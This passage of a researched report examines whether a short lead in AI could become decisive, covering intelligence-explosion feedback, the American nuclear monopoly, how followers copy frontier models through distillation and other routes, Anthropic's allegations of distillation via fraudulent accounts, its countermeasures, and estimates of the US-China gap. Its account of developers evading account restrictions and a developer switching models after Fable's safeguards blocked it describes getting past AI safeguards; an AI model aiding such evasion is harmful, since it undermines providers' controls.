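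Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling research effort eventually triples the efficiency of AI algorithms, which adds about seven points to a model's score. For the feedback to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 percent.

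The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find for the return was about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and its engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably even further below the threshold. However, 9 percent is an average over a period when the return was rising, and the return on the latest models could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

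Better evidence may not arrive in time to settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Diminishing returns and physical limits

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below one. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, then need more and more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of AI algorithms have found the same, not counting any help from AI itself.

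AI may also be good at improving only some parts of AI development. For example, it might rapidly improve the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, but code that is already 50 percent efficient can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would then come in a spurt that ends when the remaining work depends on something AI is worse at, such as choosing which research problems matter. A leader could pull ahead during the spurt, but followers would catch up once it ended.

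Chips are another limit, because testing research ideas takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. If a thousand times as many AI researchers shared the same chips, they would spend much of their time waiting. The AI Futures Project modelled this case, assuming each AI worker was as good as the best human researchers, and found that progress would be only 25 times as fast.

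This is a strong objection to unlimited growth, but it does little to refute the idea that a short lead could matter enormously. At 25 times the normal speed, a seven-month lead equals more than 14 years of ordinary progress. The same limit favours whoever has the most chips, since extra talent would do little to make up for a shortage of them.

### Keeping the best models internal

A leader can reduce copying by not releasing its best model. A rival cannot distil a model it cannot query, and the leader can still use the model for its own research. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies already have internal models more powerful than those they sell. A follower that studies only public models may therefore underestimate how far behind it is.

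But a company that doesn't sell its innovations, in order to keep them secret, loses income, and Kokotajlo lists this among the reasons a leader might fall behind. The loss could be large in AI, where revenue helps pay for the next chips. A government programme with its own money would find it easier to keep a model secret than a company that needs customers and investors.

The AI Futures Project points out that companies also learn from rivals by luring away their researchers and questioning them about technical secrets. Strict security would reduce this, but some researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones. Keeping AI models internal therefore slows copying but doesn't stop it. A leader would gain most from doing so near the runaway point, when followers have the least time to respond in the model.

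### Turning capability into power

A much better model does not by itself give its owner control of anything. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries come out ahead by spreading a major technology widely through their economies, more than by inventing it first. For example, Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use new machinery across industries. Japan's success in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s did not make it the leading economy either, partly because American businesses used computers more widely.

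These changes took decades, so by Ding's reasoning a lead of a few months at the frontier should matter little. AI has also been slow to show results. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Anthropic itself accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster than democracies.

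But Anthropic also thinks military uses would spread much faster than Ding's examples. Anthropic writes that when a model becomes better at finding software flaws or guiding swarms of drones, its government can deploy it in "weeks, not years". Computer security offers some evidence for this. With access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's history therefore gives good reason to doubt that a brief lead would bring economic dominance, but much less reason to doubt that it could help a government break into a rival's computers.

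Rivals would try to prevent this. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that resisting domination usually takes less time than achieving it, because the defender needs only enough technology to frustrate the attack. A country that feared for its computer networks could disconnect some of them, and a nuclear power could threaten retaliation. The threat might fail if the leader's AI could find and disable the weapons first, but the leader would risk nuclear retaliation if it was wrong about that.

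### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is a clear historical case of one country alone holding a weapon that looked decisive. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, far longer than any lead Sacks claims in AI.

The United States did not gain control of the world during its nuclear monopoly. In that period, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. One reason is that turning the discovery of nuclear fission into military power was slow. Wu notes that almost seven years passed between the discovery in 1938 and the first test. Even after the test, America had few bombs for much of the monopoly, needed aircraft to deliver them, and had little desire for another war. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage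 requires only the ability to dominate, so one could argue that the United States briefly had one and declined to use it. Its small arsenal makes this doubtful.

Copying helped end the monopoly. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the American work, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A leader that overestimates its lead might take risks to protect it, or wait too long to use it.

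The comparison counts against the idea that a lead of several years is always enough to become permanent, but it does not settle the argument about AI. Atomic bombs did not help American scientists design better atomic bombs. An AI lead of seven months is much shorter than America's four-year lead over the Soviet Union. It could be worth more only if AI had greatly accelerated the leader's research and the leader could use the results before its rivals copied them.

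## How followers reproduce a frontier model

Replication means reaching a capability that another developer has already shown. A follower can do this by reading papers, hiring the leader's staff, building on free models, buying training data or training on the leader's outputs. How soon it succeeds depends on which of these it can use. Most followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Leaders can copy from followers too, so copying makes up for such a gap only if it saves the follower more compute than it saves the leader.

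### Papers, people and open weights

Followers can learn a method from a published paper. After Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, any competent team could build one without repeating the research behind it. But a paper seldom includes the training data or all the small decisions that make a method work at scale. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Other companies' papers therefore haven't spared them the need to do research. Papers also help the leaders. American companies are free to use the cheaper techniques that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has published for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and software adjusts it according to whether it succeeds.

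Even if the leader publishes nothing, followers learn that such a model can be built. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. A company that knows an approach works can drop the alternatives and commit its money to that approach. DeepSeek may be an example. A source told AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI, that the company had been looking at nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

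Staff who change jobs carry know-how that papers leave out. Toner (2026), who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a valuable training secret may be only a few sentences long, and that such secrets often move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. But staff move in both directions, and the leaders can pay more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders therefore probably win the contest for talent overall, but one departing employee can still give away an idea.

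A follower can download an open-weight model, skip the most expensive early training, and adapt the model to new tasks. It does not get the training data or the full training method, so it can't easily build the next version. Open weights also spread what one follower has learned to the others. *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely train on that developer's model. The paper favours tighter controls. American developers can study the same open models.

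Followers can also buy some of what the leaders trained on. American developers pay companies such as Scale AI and Mercor for solutions written by experts, and pay other companies for practice tasks that software can grade. A supplier that keeps the right to resell a set of tasks can offer it later at a lower price, because the first customer has already covered the cost of making it. Leaders have reason to demand exclusive contracts, but less reason to pay for exclusivity once their own models can solve the tasks easily. Followers would then get older tasks cheaply, but would still have to train their own models on them.

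Anyone who stole a model's weights would immediately have all of the model's capabilities, and Toner says that AI companies therefore treat the weights as their most important secret.

### AlphaFold 2 and o1

Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 with little more than an outline. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed its results in November 2020 but described the method only briefly. David Baker's small academic team at the University of Washington got fairly close to its performance within seven months, according to Epoch AI, and published its own system, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021. DeepMind published its full method and code the same month, and another academic group then retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched its accuracy.

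Compute was not much of an obstacle to reproducing AlphaFold 2. DeepMind said it had trained the model on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks, which is within reach of a well-funded university. Academics could not have reproduced a frontier language model, however well they understood the method, because they lacked the compute.

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and OpenAI hid most of this working from users. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and let anyone download its weights. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1's took ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵. It calls the o1 figure speculative because the figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o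 and used relatively little computation in the later stages of training. Both figures exclude the experiments that came before the final training.

People disagree about how DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning ability. OpenAI accused the company of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. But DeepSeek described a version of its model, R1-Zero, that it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. If that account is right, the most valuable thing DeepSeek took from OpenAI was the knowledge that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

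The four-month and seven-month times come from followers who succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the teams that tried to reproduce o1 or AlphaFold 2 and failed, so these cases show how fast copying can be but not how fast it usually is.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and its imitator the student. The process usually goes like this.

1. The developer chooses the skills it wants, such as mathematics or programming, and collects many questions that exercise them.
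2. It sends the questions to the teacher and stores the answers, preferably with the teacher's working.
3. It throws away bad answers. For mathematics and code, software can check whether an answer is correct, and for other subjects the developer may ask another model to grade it.
4. It trains the student to predict the stored answers one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

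For each question x, training in the fourth step reduces the sum

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the teacher's t-th token and p is the probability the student gave it, having seen the question and the tokens before it. If the student thought the teacher's next word had a 10 percent chance, that word adds 2.3 to L. If training raises the probability to 80 percent, it adds only 0.2. Over millions of tokens, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

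A student model learns more from a teacher model's working than from its answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student very little about how to solve the next problem. If the teacher provides a 2,000-token solution, the student can learn to predict each of those tokens, including the ones where the teacher went back to correct a mistake.

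In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible outputs, not just the output it chose. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't expose enough information for this. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers now do.

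A follower can also use a stronger model to help train its own. CNAS describes developers using stronger models to remove errors from training data and to grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This grading matters most for tasks that simple software can't check, such as rewriting a large program in another language while keeping all its features.

### What students learn from a teacher

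DeepSeek published the best-known distillation experiment alongside R1. It produced about 800,000 examples with R1's help and used them to train smaller open models, including several Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models were trained only to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives these results.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
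|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest student came within about 10 points of R1 on all three. The smallest did well on MATH but lost most of R1's ability on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The largest student is much smaller than R1, despite their similar scores in the table. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

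The table omits the students' scores before distillation, but a July study reported by Hindustan Times gives one example. A small DeepSeek student's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. That model scored 47 percent on AIME, against 72.6 percent for the distilled one. For a small model, distillation from a strong teacher worked much better than reinforcement learning alone and took far less compute.

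Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) got very different results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT. People who compared the answers rated the imitators as competitive with ChatGPT because the imitators wrote in the same confident, well-organised way. But the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills that the training examples did not cover heavily.

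Between 2023 and 2025, developers began using student models that were more capable before training, so the examples had more ability to draw out. The examples now contained long working instead of short answers, and developers could check many of them for correctness. Developers also used far more examples. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 needed about 4 billion tokens of data, about 27 times as much as the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used.

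The 2023 finding still partly holds. Gudibande and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that their examples covered well. The models distilled from R1 did best at mathematics, which their training examples covered well. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than the full versions at recalling facts. A follower's benchmark scores can therefore make its model look closer to the leader's than it is.

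### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

The most detailed public claims about distillation come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models without permission. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

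| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
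| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Anthropic says that Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning for its Qwen models, and that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge and kept the answers for training. All the campaigns targeted models sold to the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models, which supports the idea that a leader can slow copying by holding back its best models.

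These allegations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its findings in February. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered requests for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that month.

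Even an accurate count of exchanges would be a poor measure of how much the followers learned, because an exchange could be a long solution to a hard problem or a request to tidy up an existing piece of data. Anthropic says most of Zhipu's exchanges were requests to tidy up data. Lambert estimated that the exchanges in the February disclosure totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. His team's open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where a developer would use such data. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic later reported 12.1 million, which makes a negligible effect less likely.

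### Distillation as ordinary practice

Chinese documents also describe distillation of American models. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, covered more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which showed distillation spreading from research into industry. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

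These documents are better evidence of distillation than Anthropic's counts, because Chinese researchers wrote them about their own work. But they don't show how much distillation contributed to China's best models. Many describe small experiments, and the Chinese government's guidance encourages distillation as a way to make cheap models for factories but doesn't tell companies to copy American ones.

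When American officials complained about distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials replied that it was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. According to AI Under Heaven, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, rejected the accusation of theft in August and presented distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI development open.

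The officials are right that distillation is standard practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics routinely use outputs from commercial models. American developers also trained on text from the internet without asking most of the people who wrote it, which makes some Chinese researchers unsympathetic to their complaint. However, creating fake accounts to get around a seller's restrictions is not standard practice, and a company can object to that without objecting to distillation in general. The American government has treated covert distillation as a security matter. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in July that doing it on an industrial scale could lead to sanctions if it amounted to theft.

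### How much distillation matters

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, and says it would be a mistake to make policy as if China's progress came solely from theft.

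CNAS argues the opposite, mainly from the companies' behaviour. It says that competent firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if all their effort on distillation did not pay off. Their behaviour is good evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs. But distillation costs little compared with training a frontier model, so it could easily be worth the money without being the main source of progress. CNAS also points to China's small industry for expert-written training data as a sign that Chinese developers depend on American models. But they might simply use American models because they are a cheaper source of data. If that source disappeared, China has many mathematicians and programmers who could write solutions, although hiring them would be slower and more expensive.

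A direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Lambert mainly objects that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to do itself. This training makes a model's successful methods more likely and its mistakes less likely, so the model must learn from its own attempts. Another model's attempts don't show which mistakes it would make. Producing these attempts takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs many chips even if it can train on a strong model's outputs.

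Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that reinforcement learning is increasingly critical to staying ahead and that distillation lets rivals extract the capabilities it produces. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. If a follower can get some of the same capabilities by imitation, it avoids part of that computing expense.

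Klein and Lambert can both be right, because imitation makes reinforcement learning more efficient without replacing it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries. In 64 attempts at one such problem, it has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding even once, so it usually has no success to learn from. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to about 96 percent, and reinforcement learning can begin to work. The follower must still pay for the attempts, and it needs a wide range of tasks and reliable ways to mark the answers. A stronger model can also help with the marking.

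R1-Zero shows that a developer can start without such help, though less efficiently, so cutting followers off from American models would slow them down but not stop them.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets followers do the same work with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, though it calls its evidence "shoddy". Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method, so distillation alone probably saved less. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could compete as if it had about a third. It would still be well behind, though Saif Khan, a researcher in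 Washington whom Hindustan Times quotes, thinks China's lag could almost double without distillation.

### Whether a copier can overtake

Some Chinese executives worry that distillation will keep them in second place. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other developers' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do, and that a company relying on it could keep closing the gap but would struggle to overtake. Zhang accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which the company can afford to do because it has plenty of income from other products.

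Zhang may have had other motives. According to AI Under Heaven, The Information, an American technology publication, reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The company had also banned distillation of closed models in 2023, after distilling OpenAI's, so the July decision may have been less of a change than it sounded. Still, Zhang said he expected ByteDance to fall behind without distillation, which suggests he thought it was useful.

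Zhang's argument is strongest for a company that only copies. A model trained only to imitate another has no examples of anything the model it copies can't do, and its developer must wait for a better one to copy before it can improve further. But a follower can distil first and then use reinforcement learning to go beyond what it copied. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because it had learned from versions of Opus. Distillation could also leave a follower with more compute for original research. Chinese companies have some choice over whether to use distillation this way, but AI Under Heaven argues that commercial pressure leads many of them to imitate the latest American product instead.

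### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new defences had greatly reduced copying. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent, on early evidence. The defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricted how this reasoning can move between accounts, added software that detects and blocks attempts to extract it, and banned or limited persistent offenders. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI has stepped up its detection of distillation as well.

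Anthropic's filter against distillation also affects honest customers. Anthropic says the filter wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of requests, a figure that The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* repeats. But since 24 September the company has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer, so legitimate customers can be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers have also had to change their software. Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Its willingness to risk that loss suggests that it thinks distillation harms its business.

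The claimed effect rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company says it doesn't know how long it will last. Anthropic also can't count what it fails to detect, so if a follower found a new method, the figures would overstate the effect. Even a large percentage cut can leave a lot of data. If the cut applied equally to the 190 million exchanges in the September disclosure, a 90 percent reduction would leave 19 million, more than Anthropic reported in February. A 99 percent reduction would leave 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentages refer mainly to Claude's reasoning, and exchanges without it would be less useful to a follower.

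Followers can also switch to distilling a less protected model. Before October, Anthropic saw Zhipu try to distil the computer-security skills of Anthropic's model Fable, give up because of Fable's safeguards, and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic's defences would slow Chinese developers much less if OpenAI's or Google's models remained easy to distil, and each company has an incentive to let the others bear the cost of turning customers away.

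## How far behind followers are, and what holds them back

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited both Sacks's estimate that America leads China by six to nine months and Stanford University's AI Index Report, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a lead, since there are several sensible ways to measure one and they can give very different results even for a single model.

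### Dating DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scores 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. OpenAI's o1-preview, released 130 days before R1, scores 135.3, and the December version of o1, released 34 days before R1, scores 142.3. DeepSeek was therefore about four months behind, counting from the last leading American model that R1 had caught up with, or about one month behind, counting from the first American model at least as good as R1. OpenAI probably had a model exactly as good as R1 at some point between those two releases, but it didn't release one.

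Epoch AI evidently measures a Chinese model's lag from the release of the last leading American model that it matched or passed, which gives about four months for R1. Its description of the method, read literally, would give 34 days. It describes the gap as the time since "the last time the leading US model was the same or worse" than the best Chinese one, and no American model had beaten R1's score until o1 came out. But Epoch AI reports that the gap has never been below four months. It also counts 14 months for the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4, in May 2024, which is the time since GPT-4's own release.

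By this count, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored slightly above the version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from four months earlier. The best Chinese score then barely changed for the rest of the year, so the gap had passed nine months by the end of December. Estimates made in July and December could therefore differ by five months and both be correct.

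These are all backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from forward-looking gaps, which measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. A forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and help from AI, but for older models we already know how long followers took to catch up. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores and, like Epoch AI, treats models within one point of each other as equal.

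| Leading model | First match by another American company | First match by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2 months | DeepSeek's updated R1, 5 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3 months | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, 8 months |

OpenAI's American rivals matched each model in less than half the time Chinese companies took, though two cases are too few to show a trend. A three-month delay that applied only to OpenAI could have put an American rival in first place both times, while leaving the United States ahead of China.

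### What the estimates say

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap in cyber skills. It tested whether models could find security flaws, analyse cryptography and carry out longer attacks on their own, according to *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS that cites the Financial Times. The American and British governments also jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

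Stanford's best-known figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites the figure as evidence that American leadership has weakened. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* give more recent estimates.

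| Period or date | Comparison | Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Chinese and American developers | AISI's cyber tests | 6 to 10 months | Dagens PS |
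| July 2026 | Chinese and American developers | AISI's cyber tests | about 4 months in some cases | Dagens PS |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Joint government assessment of cyber skills | about 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | Arena votes | 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023 | Elbaum |
| Late 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
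| November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI's assessment | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | Chinese models after new restrictions | Forecast | up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

Most of the estimates given in months fall between four and nine. The joint assessment is a useful check on Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. AISI's estimate of four months is consistent with the joint assessment's six, because it applied only in some cases and the Chinese model that did well in AISI's tests was GLM-5.2, not Kimi K3.

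The figure for open-weight models is lower partly because Epoch AI uses a generous test. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains that Epoch AI recalculates its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI used its best estimate of each score instead, the average gap would be six months.

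The same open models trailed by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. OpenAI's pace isn't the pace of the whole frontier, but much the same data could support an estimate of four, six or eight months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so estimates of China's lag also depend on the choice of test.

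### Percentages and months

A small percentage gap in scores can mean a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores only 16 percent lower than GPT-5, although OpenAI released them 29 months apart. At that pace of progress, a model 2.7 percent behind GPT-5 would be about five months behind.

Arena's scores have a similar problem because they work roughly like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores predicts the winner. If the best American model has 1,500 points, a Chinese model 2.7 percent behind has 1,460, and voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, nobody's votes would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The fall from 17 percent to 2.7 percent is good evidence that voters see less difference between the models than they did in 2023. It doesn't show how many months China needs to catch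 up, and casual voters may not ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

The percentage gap also varies between indexes, because the choice of benchmarks can widen or narrow it even when the models stay the same. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 percent below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

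Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the measurements have less influence than people suppose. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up or even winning. She argues that people mistake China's ambitions and resources for capabilities it already has.

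### Unreleased models

All these comparisons leave out the more powerful models that developers have not released. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that Epoch AI probably understates the American lead because it dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months for this, which would turn a seven-month gap into nine. That adjustment is the writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check.

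Chinese developers sometimes hold models back too. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites a report that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 because it feared it couldn't serve users properly. Only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should therefore be added to the gap.

### Why followers need chips

A developer short of chips has trouble running experiments, training models and serving customers. Experiments need so much compute partly because, as Epoch AI points out, an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers have to test it at a larger scale. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, so companies with more chips benefit more from them.

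Training takes time even when a follower knows exactly what to do. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, a developer that learned all of a closed model's secrets on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. A follower that first has to work out the secrets will take longer.

Chip shortages have probably been most visible after training, when customers start using a model. The first Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, did very well on benchmarks but ran so slowly that users complained, and the company acknowledged the complaints on X. According to Mint, the shortage helps explain why Chinese developers release their models openly, since companies with more chips can then run the models for customers. But the developer earns less when other companies run its model. China's six leading AI companies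 together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, which leaves them less money for the next model.

Lennart Heim, a compute expert then at the research institute RAND, compares chips to factory equipment. A company with a few production lines can still make one excellent product, but fewer products than a company with ten factories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses this argument to explain why export controls affect China's whole AI industry more than any single training run. One impressive Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that China has enough chips.

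### The size of the compute gap

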